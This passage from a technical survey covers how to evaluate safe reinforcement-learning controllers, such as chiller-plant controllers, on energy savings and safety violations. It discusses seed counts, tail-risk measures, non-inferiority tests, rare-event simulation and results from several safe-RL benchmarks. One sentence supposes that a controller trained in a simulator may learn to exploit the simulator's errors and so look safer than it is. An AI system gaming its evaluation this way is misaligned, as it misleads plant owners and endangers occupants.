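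Ninety days without a violation give an upper bound of about 12 units with violations a year, whatever unit the evaluator treats as independent. If the unit is a five-minute step, the limit seems to be 12 steps, or one hour a year. If it is a day, the limit is 12 days. If violations come in five-day hot spells, the limit is about 12 spells, which could mean 60 days with violations. The one-hour limit is far too optimistic because a plant that is too warm at 14:00 will probably still be too warm at 14:05.

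Dependence causes the same problem for error bars. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the general rule that "the unit of resampling should follow the unit of variation". If a plant's conditions persist for several days, an evaluator could compute an interval by resampling whole weeks, which keeps each hot spell intact.

A trial can't show how a controller handles dangerous conditions that never occurred, whatever the unit of counting. For example, ninety days without a violation in a mild summer don't show how it would handle a heatwave. Retraining also makes a clean record less informative. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues retrained daily, so a clean record from June would describe a somewhat different controller from the one running in August. Pooling a month of data from each of ten plants is quicker than running one plant for ten months, but the plants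 may share the same weather and the same software fault.

### Training runs as trials

Claims about a learning method, rather than one installed controller, require counting independent training runs. A thousand simulated days with one trained policy provide a thousand trials of that policy, but they count as only one trial of the method that produced it. *Why2Speak* (2026) therefore uses training runs, not individual test examples, as the unit of analysis when it compares RL reward objectives.

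The exact version of the rule of three can be applied to training runs. If all three seeds produce safe controllers, the method could still produce an unsafe one up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. This bound falls to 45% with five safe runs and 26% with ten, and lowering it to 5% takes about 60.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues showed that a few seeds can give misleading results even for average performance. They trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave *p* = 0.0016. The exact p-value may be unreliable because neighbouring points on a learning curve are correlated. Still, a researcher comparing a new method with a baseline could have published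 a difference like this as an improvement.

In another of their comparisons, the algorithm ACKTR scored 44% higher on average than DDPG on a walking task, but the 95% interval ran from 81% worse to 112% better. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Some papers reported only their best few runs, which made the problem worse.

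Two years later, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measuring reliability as well as typical performance. They separate dispersion, the width of the middle half of the results, from risk, which they measure with CVaR. For rewards the bad tail is the lower one, so their CVaR is the average of the lowest results. They apply it in several places:

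| Where the variation occurs | What CVaR measures |
|---|---|
| Within one training run | The worst drops from one evaluation to the next, and the worst drops below the best level so far |
| Across training runs | The final performance of the worst runs |
| Across repeated runs of one trained policy | The worst runs of that policy |

An owner who buys one trained controller mostly needs to know how reliably that controller performs when it is run repeatedly. A vendor that trains a new controller for every building also needs to know how much results vary across training runs, since some customers will get the worse controllers. Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots and four on Atari games, and found that the algorithm with the best median performance was not always the most reliable. They also divide their measures by a typical level or range of performance, because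 variability tends to grow with it. That makes sense for game scores but not for a plant's safety violations, because a temperature limit stays the same however much energy the controller saves.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, worked out how many runs the published comparisons would have needed. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how far the reported scores could move by chance. Papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs, but median scores needed closer to 50 to 100. The evaluation procedure could matter as much as the algorithm. Under the favourable scoring procedure that the CURL paper had used for its own method, the older method DER scored far above CURL's published result.

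Agarwal and colleagues recommend three methods for reporting results from a small number of runs. The first is a bootstrap interval, calculated by resampling the runs within each task thousands of times, recomputing the overall score each time and taking the middle 95% of the scores. They caution that these intervals are too narrow with only three runs. The second is to use the interquartile mean as the overall score. This is the average of the middle half of all runs, which is steadier than a median and less sensitive to outliers than a mean. The third is a performance profile, which plots the share of runs above each possible score.

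Because the interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of runs, it is a good measure of typical performance but a poor measure of safety. If 20% of training runs produce a controller that damages the plant, the interquartile mean is the same whether the damage costs a thousand euros or a million. A performance profile would at least show those runs, provided that damage lowers the score.

### What RL studies report now

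Several 2026 papers follow the advice on intervals. *XQCfD* (2026) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals over ten seeds. *CIG* (2026) does much the same with five seeds and calls the method the "community accepted way" to get statistically significant results. However, *RL-IF* (2026) promises a minimum of only three seeds, with standard errors. *CRAX* (2026), a safety benchmark, found that three seeds were often too few to rank the methods.

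*What Broke & Why* (2026), on RL for language models, calculates the seeds that a claimed gain requires. The standard formula for each of the two methods in a comparison is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true gain, σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With a σ of about 5 percentage points, a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds. Other systems have their own σ, which an evaluator has to measure before using the formula.

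Even a well-estimated mean may be far from the score of every run. Suppose 70 of 100 training runs score 800 and the other 30 fail and score 0. The mean is 560, with a 95% interval from about 490 to 630, and no run scored near that range. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is wider, from about 190 to 930, but still excludes all 30 failures.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and these runs fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. About two thirds of the score distributions failed a test for normality. A standard deviation describes the variation between runs, while a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean (*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot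 Navigation*, 2026). Adding runs narrows the interval but does not reduce the share that fail.

Tanaka and Mahmood prefer to report the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range of scores. On 21 tasks that all the compared methods could learn to some degree, the gap averaged 29% for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, a method that plans with a learned model. A narrow gap does not show that a method works, since runs that all fail are also consistent. In 17 of the 48 tasks in that comparison, even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. Estimating these percentiles also takes many runs. The chance that at least one run comes from the true worst 5% is 23% with five runs, 40% with ten and 95% with 59.

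Measures of tail risk also appear in applied work. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) computes CVaR and measures of dispersion over repeated runs of each trained policy. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of simulated epidemic control, combined the reliability measures of Chan and colleagues with measures specific to epidemics. The resulting ranking was very similar to the one from the epidemic measures alone, with the same algorithm first. This is mildly reassuring for that one problem, but it is little evidence about cases in which the two kinds of measure conflict, which is when an owner would need both.

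### Testing for savings and safety together

An evaluator who has intervals for both energy and violations must still decide what counts as success. Saving energy without significantly increasing violations is a common but weak standard, because the error bars in a small enough trial are so wide that it will nearly always find no significant increase.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator fixes a margin *m* before the trial, the largest increase in violations that the owner would accept, and the data then have to rule out anything worse. Write $L_E$ for the one-sided 95% lower bound on the energy saving and $U_V$ for the one-sided 95% upper bound on the extra violations. The joint test claims success only if

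$$L_E > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad U_V < m$$

In an example trial, the estimated saving is 9%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The lower bound is 9 − 1.645 × 2 = 5.7%, so the saving passes. Violations rise by an estimated 0.4 hours a day, and the margin is 1.0.

| Standard error of the extra violations | Upper bound, hours a day | Below the margin of 1.0? | Result of the joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
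| 0.5 | 1.22 | No | Fail |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | Yes | Pass |

The estimated increase is the same in both rows. The first trial fails because its estimate is too imprecise, so the failure does not prove that the controller is unsafe. Its increase of 0.4 is less than one standard error, so anyone using the weak argument would have declared the controller safe. Reducing the standard error from 0.5 to 0.3 takes about 2.8 times as many days if the days are independent.

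Online services already use this kind of rule. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a product change. At least one success metric must improve, and every guardrail metric, such as podcast listening in a test meant to increase music listening, must stay within its margin. Medicine has a similar tradition. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) covers showing that one treatment's risk profile is non-inferior to another's.

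Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric becomes significantly worse, even by less than its margin. If the standard error in the chiller example were 0.1, the upper bound would be 0.56, well within the margin, but the data would also show clearly that violations had increased, so the learned controller would fail Spotify's rule. An owner who had chosen the margin carefully might still accept the controller, because the margin was set to the amount of deterioration they could tolerate.

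### Two tests without a correction

Running several tests usually increases the chance of a false success. The US drug regulator's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) gives the example of a drug that could be approved on any one of several measures. If each measure has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the overall chance is about 5% for two independent measures and 22% for ten. Keeping the overall chance at 2.5% then requires a stricter threshold for each test.

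The joint test doesn't have this problem, because the controller must pass both parts. A success claim is false if the controller saves no energy, or if its extra violations reach the margin. In the first case, the controller passes the energy test at most 5% of the time, and it can't pass both tests more often than it passes that one. The same reasoning applies to the safety test in the second case. The chance of a false claim is therefore at most 5% without any correction, however the two measurements are correlated.

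Some statisticians object that requiring a controller to pass both tests at the 5% level is too strict. If a controller is unacceptable on both counts and the tests are independent, it has a 0.25% chance of passing both (0.05 × 0.05). Raising each threshold to about 22% would still approve only 5% of such controllers. But a controller with a large, real saving passes the energy test almost every time, so if its extra violations were exactly at the margin, the relaxed rule would approve it about 22% of the time. The FDA rejects even small increases in the threshold, to 6% or 7%, when a drug has to work on every measure. *A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority* (2023) instead calculates one adjusted threshold from the least favourable combination of true effects, which avoids assuming that a bad treatment fails on everything.

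A correction does become necessary if the company will claim success when any one of several measures improves, such as energy use, peak demand or maintenance costs. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that dividing the 5% among those success measures is enough, and that each safety measure can keep its full 5%.

Requiring a controller to pass both tests lowers statistical power, the chance that a truly better controller will pass. If each test has 80% power and they are independent, the joint test has 64%. With ten independent safety measures at 80% power each, fewer than 11% of good controllers would pass all ten. Raising each of two tests to 90% power raises joint power to about 81%, but takes roughly 39% more data at the 5% level. A long list of safety measures therefore needs a larger trial, or evaluators will be tempted to drop the measures that are hardest to pass.

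### Choosing the margin

As with a cost limit, the evaluator has to choose the margin in advance, because someone who has already seen an upper bound of 1.22 can easily find reasons to accept 1.25. The evaluator also has to justify the margin in terms of harm. If the incumbent violates the limit for half an hour a day, a margin of one hour allows the total to triple. Margins can also accumulate. If each new controller may be an hour a day worse than the one before it, five replacements could add five hours a day.

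A small average increase also doesn't rule out a rare disaster that never happened during the trial. The FDA suggests collecting data on critical but infrequent events anyway, and possibly including them in a composite such as "heart attack, stroke or death". A building trial could similarly combine temperature violations and plant shutdowns. The FDA warns that a composite can mislead when its parts differ in importance, and asks for the results of each part. In one kidney-disease trial it describes, 52% of first events were a doubling of a blood measurement and 29% were deaths. The imbalance could be much worse in a chiller trial, with hundreds of small temperature violations and perhaps one shutdown.

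Rare events can have their own margin, but testing against it takes very long trials. If the incumbent from the earlier example is known to have 4 violations a year and the owner would accept fewer than 6, six months without a violation would be enough to pass, since the rule of three gives a limit of 3 divided by half a year, or 6 a year. But a learned controller exactly as safe as the incumbent has only a 14% chance of going six months without a violation. Giving it an 80% chance of passing takes about eight years of operation, or one year at eight similar plants with independent violations. Video-streaming trials can collect years of viewing in a short time, but the rarity of stalls still limits what they can detect.

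### Stress tests and rare-event simulation

Few owners will wait eight years, so engineers also create dangerous conditions on purpose. In a stress test, they might freeze a sensor at a plausible value or trip a chiller on the hottest afternoon of the year. They can run some of these tests on the real plant, with operators standing by, and the rest in a simulator. The tests show how bad the violation gets and how quickly the controller recovers, but not how often such conditions will occur.

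A fair comparison uses the same scenarios for both controllers, but those scenarios may still favour one of them. Scenarios drawn from the site's incident log favour the incumbent, because engineers have probably added a rule after each past incident. Automated search can find conditions nobody thought of by repeatedly changing the weather, the load and the faults to make the outcome worse. A search that finds no failure is more convincing if it made more attempts, so both controllers should get the same number.

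Rare-event simulation is meant to estimate how often rare failures occur. If extremely hot days make up one day in 1,000, and the learned controller fails only on 10% of those days, its overall failure rate is one day in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would need about a million days to see 100 failures. An evaluator could instead simulate 1,000 extremely hot days, see about 100 failures, and multiply the 10% failure rate by the 0.1% frequency of such days. This gives the same overall rate with a thousandth of the computation.

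Importance sampling generalises this method. The evaluator draws conditions $x_i$ from a distribution *g* in which dangerous days are common, and weights every failure by how much rarer its conditions are under the realistic distribution *f*:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{failure on day } i]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose the supply water passes 46°F on one simulated day in ten. The evaluator saves the plant's state each time this happens and starts many new runs from there, with fresh random weather and loads. If one in ten of these runs passes 48°F, and one in ten of the runs restarted from that point passes 50°F, the estimated probability of reaching 50°F is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one day in 1,000. Each stage needs only a few hundred runs. The method works when a failure develops gradually and is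 less useful when it happens all at once, as with a software crash.

Both techniques rely on knowing which conditions are likely to cause failures. In the hot-day example, the evaluator assumed that ordinary days are safe. By the rule of three, simulating 1,000 ordinary days without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 0.3% on their failure rate, which is 30 times the rate estimated from the hot days.

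The simulator is a larger problem than random error, because more runs reduce random error but do not correct a wrong model. If the real climate produces three extremely hot days in 1,000 instead of one, the true failure rate is three times the estimate. If the simulator leaves out a valve that sticks and causes a failure once every five years, those failures alone occur at more than five times the estimated rate. A learned controller trained in the same simulator may also have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, which would make it look safer than it is, both on its own and compared with an incumbent that engineers tuned on the real plant.

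Evaluators can partly check a simulator against events that are common enough to count. If it predicts that the supply water will exceed 44°F on 20 days in a season and the real plant exceeds it on 45 days, nobody should trust its estimate for 50°F. Agreement at 44°F is weaker evidence for the 50°F estimate than disagreement is against it, since the equipment may behave differently near its maximum capacity.

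## Benchmark experiments that score return and safety cost

Safe-RL benchmarks run several controllers on exactly the same simulated task, mostly with small robots and more recently with industrial planning problems. The controllers can be compared this way even if the simulator is too inaccurate to predict how often a real plant will fail. Most published figures that report return and safety cost together come from these benchmarks, because the runs take little compute and anyone can repeat them.

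### How a benchmark works

Each task consists of a simulated machine, a reward, a separate safety cost and usually a cost limit. In the Goal task of *CRAX*, a benchmark from June 2026, a small ball moves around an arena towards a series of targets. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = \alpha_{\text{dist}}\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \alpha_{\text{goal}}\, n_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the current target and $n_t$ is the number of targets reached in that step. The arena also contains circular hazard zones, which add a safety cost of

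$$c_t = \sum_i c_{\text{prox}} \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_i}{r_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to the centre of zone *i* and $r_i$ is the zone's radius, so the cost is zero outside the zone and grows towards the centre. The shortest route to a target often crosses a hazard. In one example run, PPO, which ignores the safety cost, went straight through the hazards and reached 33 targets. CRPO, a constrained method, steered around most of the hazards and reached 31 targets.

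After training, the evaluator runs the final controller many times, averages the total reward and total cost per run (an "episode" in this literature), and compares the average cost with the limit.

Safety Gym (Ray and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern of scoring both return and safety cost. Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it as *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) after a component it relied on lost support. They added robots, speed limits, camera-based tasks and multi-robot tasks, and ran 16 algorithms across 54 environments. *GUARD* (2023) offered another customisable set of robots, tasks and constraints.

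*CRAX* takes some of its tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor. On three shared tasks, its top speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. The full set of experiments took two weeks instead of close to a year, which made it practical to repeat each one with many seeds. Most of the inherited tasks are deliberately harder than the originals, so their scores can't be compared with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

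### Eight methods on 24 tests

*CRAX* has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty.

| Task | Machine | Aim | What adds safety cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ball | Reach targets | Entering or hitting hazards | 12 hazards become 20, of which 8 are solid |
| Circle | Ball | Orbit a fixed point | Leaving the arena, entering hazards | Smaller arena, two hazards added |
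| Push | Ball | Push a block to a target | Entering or hitting hazards | The target starts to move |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Move forward | Exceeding a speed limit | Limit falls from 1.41 to 0.71 m/s |
| Height | Humanoid | Move forward | Rising above a low ceiling | Ceiling falls from 1.30 to 1.00 m |
| Lift | Six-legged robot | Walk forward | Restricted feet touching the floor | Two restricted feet become four |
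| Pathway | Two-legged robot | Follow a path | Stepping in hazard zones, falling | Largest gap between zones falls from 6 to 2 m |
| Reach | Two-link arm | Touch a target | The arm crossing a hazard | Four hazards become ten |

The experiment compared seven safe-RL methods and unconstrained PPO. Each training run lasted 500 million steps, with ten seeds for every combination of method, task and level. Each final controller then ran for 128 evaluation episodes. A chiller plant that makes a decision every five minutes would need about 4,750 years to collect that many training steps, so the results concern what these methods can learn from a fast simulator.

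A method counted as safe on a test if its average safety cost was below 25. The safe method with the highest reward won the test.

| Method | How it handles safety cost | Wins out of 24 | Share of tests on which it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty weight during training | 2 | 96% |
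| PPOPID | Adjusts that weight with a PID rule | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Tells the controller how much of its safety budget remains | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost exceeds the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update's size and expected cost | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves reward when within the limit and reduces cost otherwise | 3 | 58% |

The percentages are shares of tests, not episodes. P3O was safe on 17 of the 24 tests and PPO-Lagrangian on 23, but either could have had violations in many episodes.

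P3O would suit an engineer who can train all eight methods, check each controller's safety cost in the simulator and discard the unsafe ones. Wins matter most to that engineer, and P3O gave the best remaining controller on a third of the tests. Someone who has to commit to one method without that check would be better off with PPO-Lagrangian, which failed once, while P3O failed seven times. FOCOPS, with six wins and four failures, is a reasonable compromise. Win counts ignore margins, so a method that finished 1% behind the winner on every test would have no wins.

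The PPOCost results support the argument against fixed penalty weights. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward. It stayed within the cost limit on seven of the eight level-1 tasks but on only two at level 3, so a penalty that was sufficient for an easy version of a task was usually too weak for a hard one.

The Height and Pathway tasks hardly tested safety at level 1, because even PPO stayed within the cost limit of 25. Those tasks therefore compared the methods on reward alone, and PPO had the highest reward on one of them. The limit also means something different on each task, because the costs measure different things.

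*CRAX* retrained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35. The method adapted to both, but tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. An owner who asks for a slightly stricter limit may therefore lose more reward than results at the looser limit suggest.

The results also depend on the controller getting good measurements. In the main experiment, controllers received exact readings of their own joints and simulated distance sensors. Four of the methods were also tested with camera images instead. On five of the eight level-1 tasks, none of the four, including PPO, learned a meaningful policy. On the other three, they earned less reward and stayed within the limit less reliably. Plants rarely use cameras for control, but they have missing and faulty sensors, which these scores don't cover. The final scores also leave out violations during training,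 and the rankings can change with tuning.

### How many seeds were enough

To choose the number of seeds, *CRAX* trained every method 20 times on all eight level-1 tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval of the final score narrowed as seeds were added. The figures below are averaged over tasks, methods, and both reward and cost.

| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval, as a share of the mean |
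|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, a method with an average reward of 100 would typically have an interval from 60 to 140, which is too wide to separate it from most competitors. Using more than five seeds narrowed the interval only slightly on most tasks. With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was about 5% on Goal and Circle but around 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn anything useful.

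An interval from a few seeds can also be narrow by chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A researcher could not have detected this from the three-seed results alone.

The same uncertainty applies to the label "safe", which *CRAX* assigns based on average cost alone. If a method's average cost is 24 and the interval's half-width is 22%, the interval runs from about 19 to 29, so the true average could easily be over the limit of 25. If the upper end of the interval had to be below 25, as in a non-inferiority test, methods that deliberately run close to the limit would fail more often, which would favor cautious methods.

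### What an average cost of 18 can mean

A controller with a safety cost of 0 in six out of every ten episodes and 60 in the other four has an average cost of 24, which is within a limit of 25.

*SB-TRPO* adds two measures that expose such cases. If episode *i* has return $R_i$ and cost $C_i$, then over *N* episodes

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbb{1}[C_i = 0]$$

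The safety probability is the share of episodes without any violation. The safe reward is the average return, counting every episode with a violation as zero.

The study tested its own method, also called SB-TRPO, and ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. The ten other methods all trained with a cost limit of zero. All the results below would pass the more usual limit of 25. The last column is the average cost divided by the share of episodes with violations.

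| Method and task | Average cost | Episodes without a violation | Average cost of an episode with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, Car Circle | 22 | 86% | About 160 |
| SB-TRPO, Point Goal | 18 | 68% | About 56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Swimmer Velocity | 6.3 | 33% | About 9 |

The controller with the lowest average cost had the most frequent violations. TRPO-Lagrangian had small violations in two thirds of its episodes on Swimmer Velocity, while PPO-Lagrangian's violations on Car Circle were rare but severe. The table is not a ranking of the methods, because the tasks differ.

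Setting the limit to zero did not produce perfect safety either. On Point Goal, C-TRPO had the highest share of violation-free episodes, at 88%, but its average reward was negative. Raising the competitors' limit from zero to 15 made them clearly less safe on the easier tasks without improving reward much. On the harder tasks, it increased reward modestly but clearly reduced safety.

Ranking methods by safe reward can favor a less safe method. On Point Goal, FOCOPS had a safe reward of 2.2 and SB-TRPO had 1.6, although FOCOPS violated the constraint in about two thirds of its episodes and SB-TRPO in about one third. FOCOPS scored higher because it earned so much reward in its episodes without violations. For this reason, *SB-TRPO* compares safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%.

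Setting the return to zero on days with violations penalizes them only if zero is a bad score. A chiller controller's reward is usually the negative of its energy use, so every normal day has a negative return, and a day with a violation would score better than any safe day. An evaluator could avoid most of this problem by measuring energy saved relative to the incumbent, so that a day with a violation counts as a day with no saving.

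### Normalised costs and small samples

Offline RL trains a controller entirely from recorded data, which is attractive for a plant that has years of logs and no tolerance for experiments. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark called DSRL for this setting, with 38 tasks. It rescales the return *R* and cost *C* of a controller as

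$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C}{\kappa}$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task and κ is the cost limit (with a small correction in case κ is zero). A controller counts as safe if its normalised cost is below 1. Each published figure averages 20 evaluation episodes, three seeds and three different cost limits.

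Dividing each cost by the limit makes results easy to read. *GUARD* instead divides each cost by the cost of TRPO, which ignores safety. A value of 0.2 then means a cost of 40 on a task where TRPO's cost is 200, and a cost of 10 where it is 50. Readers can see how much a method reduced cost relative to an unconstrained one, but not whether it met any limit.

Averaging over three limits can hide a failure at the strictest one. If the limits were 10, 20 and 40 and a controller had a cost of 15 each time, its normalised costs would be 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, so the controller would count as safe despite exceeding the strictest limit by half. Averaging over tasks can also make a method count as unsafe when it stays within the limit on most of them. In the main results of Liu and colleagues, a method that imitates only safe recordings had normalised costs of 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25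 on three driving tasks, and its average of 1.2 counts as unsafe.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use one cost limit per task, 10 or 5 depending on the simulator, and also use 20 episodes and three seeds. They report that their method, FOCAL, has a normalised cost of at most 1 on every task. They point out that this criterion restricts only the average episode cost, even though FOCAL is designed to avoid violations in every state.

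An average over three seeds can hide a run that exceeds the cost limit. On the CarGoal2 task, for example, FOCAL's mean cost was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three training runs. Costs cannot be negative, so the three values must be close to 1.9, 0 and 0. One run therefore produced a controller with nearly twice the permitted cost, but the method still passed.

Running more evaluation episodes gives a tighter bound on the violation rate. If a controller completes 20 independent episodes without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 14% of episodes. With 128 episodes, the number *CRAX* uses, also without a violation, the bound would be 2.3%.

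### Industrial planning tasks with a known optimum

The benchmark of Ramanujam and colleagues, SafeOR-Gym, is closer to the decisions that companies actually make. Its nine environments are:

- two versions of batch scheduling in a chemical plant
- switching power generators on and off
- deciding where to build generators and power lines
- blending raw materials into products that meet quality limits
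- ordering stock along a supply chain
- running batteries on a power grid
- scheduling compressor maintenance
- scheduling production at a plant that separates air into liquid gases

Most of the test problems have no randomness, so a commercial optimisation program can compute the highest reward possible without violating any constraint. Readers can then see how far a learned controller falls short of the optimum, which the robot benchmarks don't show. Ramanujam and colleagues call a problem solved to "reasonable optimality" if an algorithm gets within 35% of the optimal reward with a violation below 25, averaged over ten evaluation episodes.

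At least one of the eight learned methods met this standard on five of the eight problems discussed in detail: stock ordering, generator switching, grid batteries, and compressor maintenance with and without random failures. None met it on blending or on either version of batch scheduling. These problems were not large; the blending problem, for example, had two inputs, two products, four blenders and six time periods.

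The likely reason, according to Ramanujam and colleagues, is that a small change in an action can make a schedule infeasible, for example by assigning a task to a machine that is still busy. RL methods improve a controller in small steps and rely on results changing gradually. Constraints that take effect several periods after a decision also make it harder to learn which decision caused a violation. Many plants have such schedules, so good scores on robot tasks are weak evidence that a method will work in those plants.

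A threshold of 35% is also very loose for deciding whether to replace an incumbent. Suppose the cheapest possible operation costs 100 and the incumbent costs 110. A learned controller that costs 130 would reach reasonable optimality but still be a poor replacement. On the problems without randomness, no learned controller can beat the optimisation program within the constraints, so RL can offer at most faster decisions to a company that already uses such a program. The comparison is less fair to RL when compressors fail at random, because the program's optimum is calculated as if every failure were known in advance.

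The study also found that scores from the end of training can differ greatly from scores in a separate evaluation. It flagged gaps of more than 100 units and more than 30%. P3O had such a gap in cost on four of the eight problems. Benchmarks that report only the last training episodes, as *SB-TRPO* does, may therefore show somewhat different performance from what an owner would get.

### Learned against classical control

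Most of these benchmarks compare learned methods only with each other, which is their main limitation for anyone deciding whether to replace an incumbent. *CRAX* lists the absence of model-based methods as a limitation, and its eight wins for P3O don't show how P3O would perform against a PID loop or MPC. Even the imitation methods in the DSRL benchmark copy learned controllers, because Liu and colleagues generated the recordings with safe-RL algorithms. In a real plant, the logs would mostly come from the incumbent.

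An earlier benchmark, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), does include classical controllers. It simulates a cart that balances a pole and a drone that moves in one or two dimensions. It applies the same constraints and disturbances to every method and provides the equations of motion, which classical methods need but ordinary RL methods do not use.

The classical controllers include MPC and the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which calculates a feedback rule from a linear model of the system. The RL algorithms are PPO and SAC, both of which are standard. GP-MPC combines the two approaches by starting MPC with an approximate model and using data to correct it. It also estimates how uncertain its predictions are and keeps further from the limits when the uncertainty is greater.

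All these approaches could balance the pole and follow a path with the drone, but they made different errors. LQR had fairly large tracking errors on the drone because its linear model is inaccurate for fast manoeuvres. PPO and SAC followed the path with slow oscillations. On the cart, GP-MPC started with a model whose parameters were 150% too high and still closely matched an LQR controller that had the correct values.

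Yuan and colleagues then had the drone follow a path that went outside its permitted area, so that perfect tracking would break the constraints. GP-MPC stayed within the constraints and gave up some tracking accuracy. PPO with a safety layer, which corrects actions that seem likely to cause a violation, struggled to track the path while staying within the constraints. MPC that used an inaccurate model without correcting it had more violations than GP-MPC.

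A robustness test used a pole of a different length from the one the controllers had been designed or trained for. This affected LQR and GP-MPC less than the RL controllers. Training PPO on a range of pole lengths helped. Another RL method, trained against an opponent that disturbed its inputs, performed well with noisy inputs but less well with a different pole length.

These results favour controllers that use a model, but they don't show that classical control beats learning. GP-MPC is partly learned, and it did better than MPC without the learned correction. The systems are also small and have well-known equations, which is the easiest case for a model-based method. Yuan and colleagues say that such comparisons depend on careful tuning and that they did not try to find the best settings. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) later found that treating learned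 and classical drone controllers unequally can lead to misleading conclusions.

The controllers differed most clearly in how much data they needed. Before any training, GP-MPC performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience, and it reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the model it started with. On the cart, PPO with a safety layer eventually kept to the constraints about as well as GP-MPC, but it needed far more training examples, each of which would have risked damage on a real machine.

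## Violations and losses while the controller is learning

Benchmark tables usually score each controller after training. *CRAX* also recorded how four methods behaved while they learned its Velocity task, in which a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS all finished within the cost limit, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself.

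The final table omits violations and losses during training because it describes only the last controller in a long series. Training repeatedly replaces the controller with a slightly different version, and each version operates the system for a while. The early versions harm nobody in a simulator, but when a controller learns on site, as in the chiller plants of Luo and colleagues, every version affects the building's occupants.

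### Cost rate

Ray and colleagues included the cost rate in their 2019 rankings to capture this harm. It divides all the safety costs of a training run by its number of steps *N*:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t$$

The main argument for the cost rate $\rho_c$ is that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Unlike a total, the rate also allows comparisons between training runs of somewhat different lengths. It includes costs below the limit because the same amount of cost usually carries the same risk above or below the limit. It is also easy to compare with a limit $d$ on cost per episode, since the average training episode met the limit if $\rho_c T \le d$, where $T$ is the average number of steps in an episode. For a chiller plant with 288 steps a day and a daily limit of 3 violating steps, that means a cost rate of at most about 1%.

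Ray and colleagues also want the score to cover everything the controller did while learning. Separate test episodes can miss harm because evaluators often switch off exploration during them.

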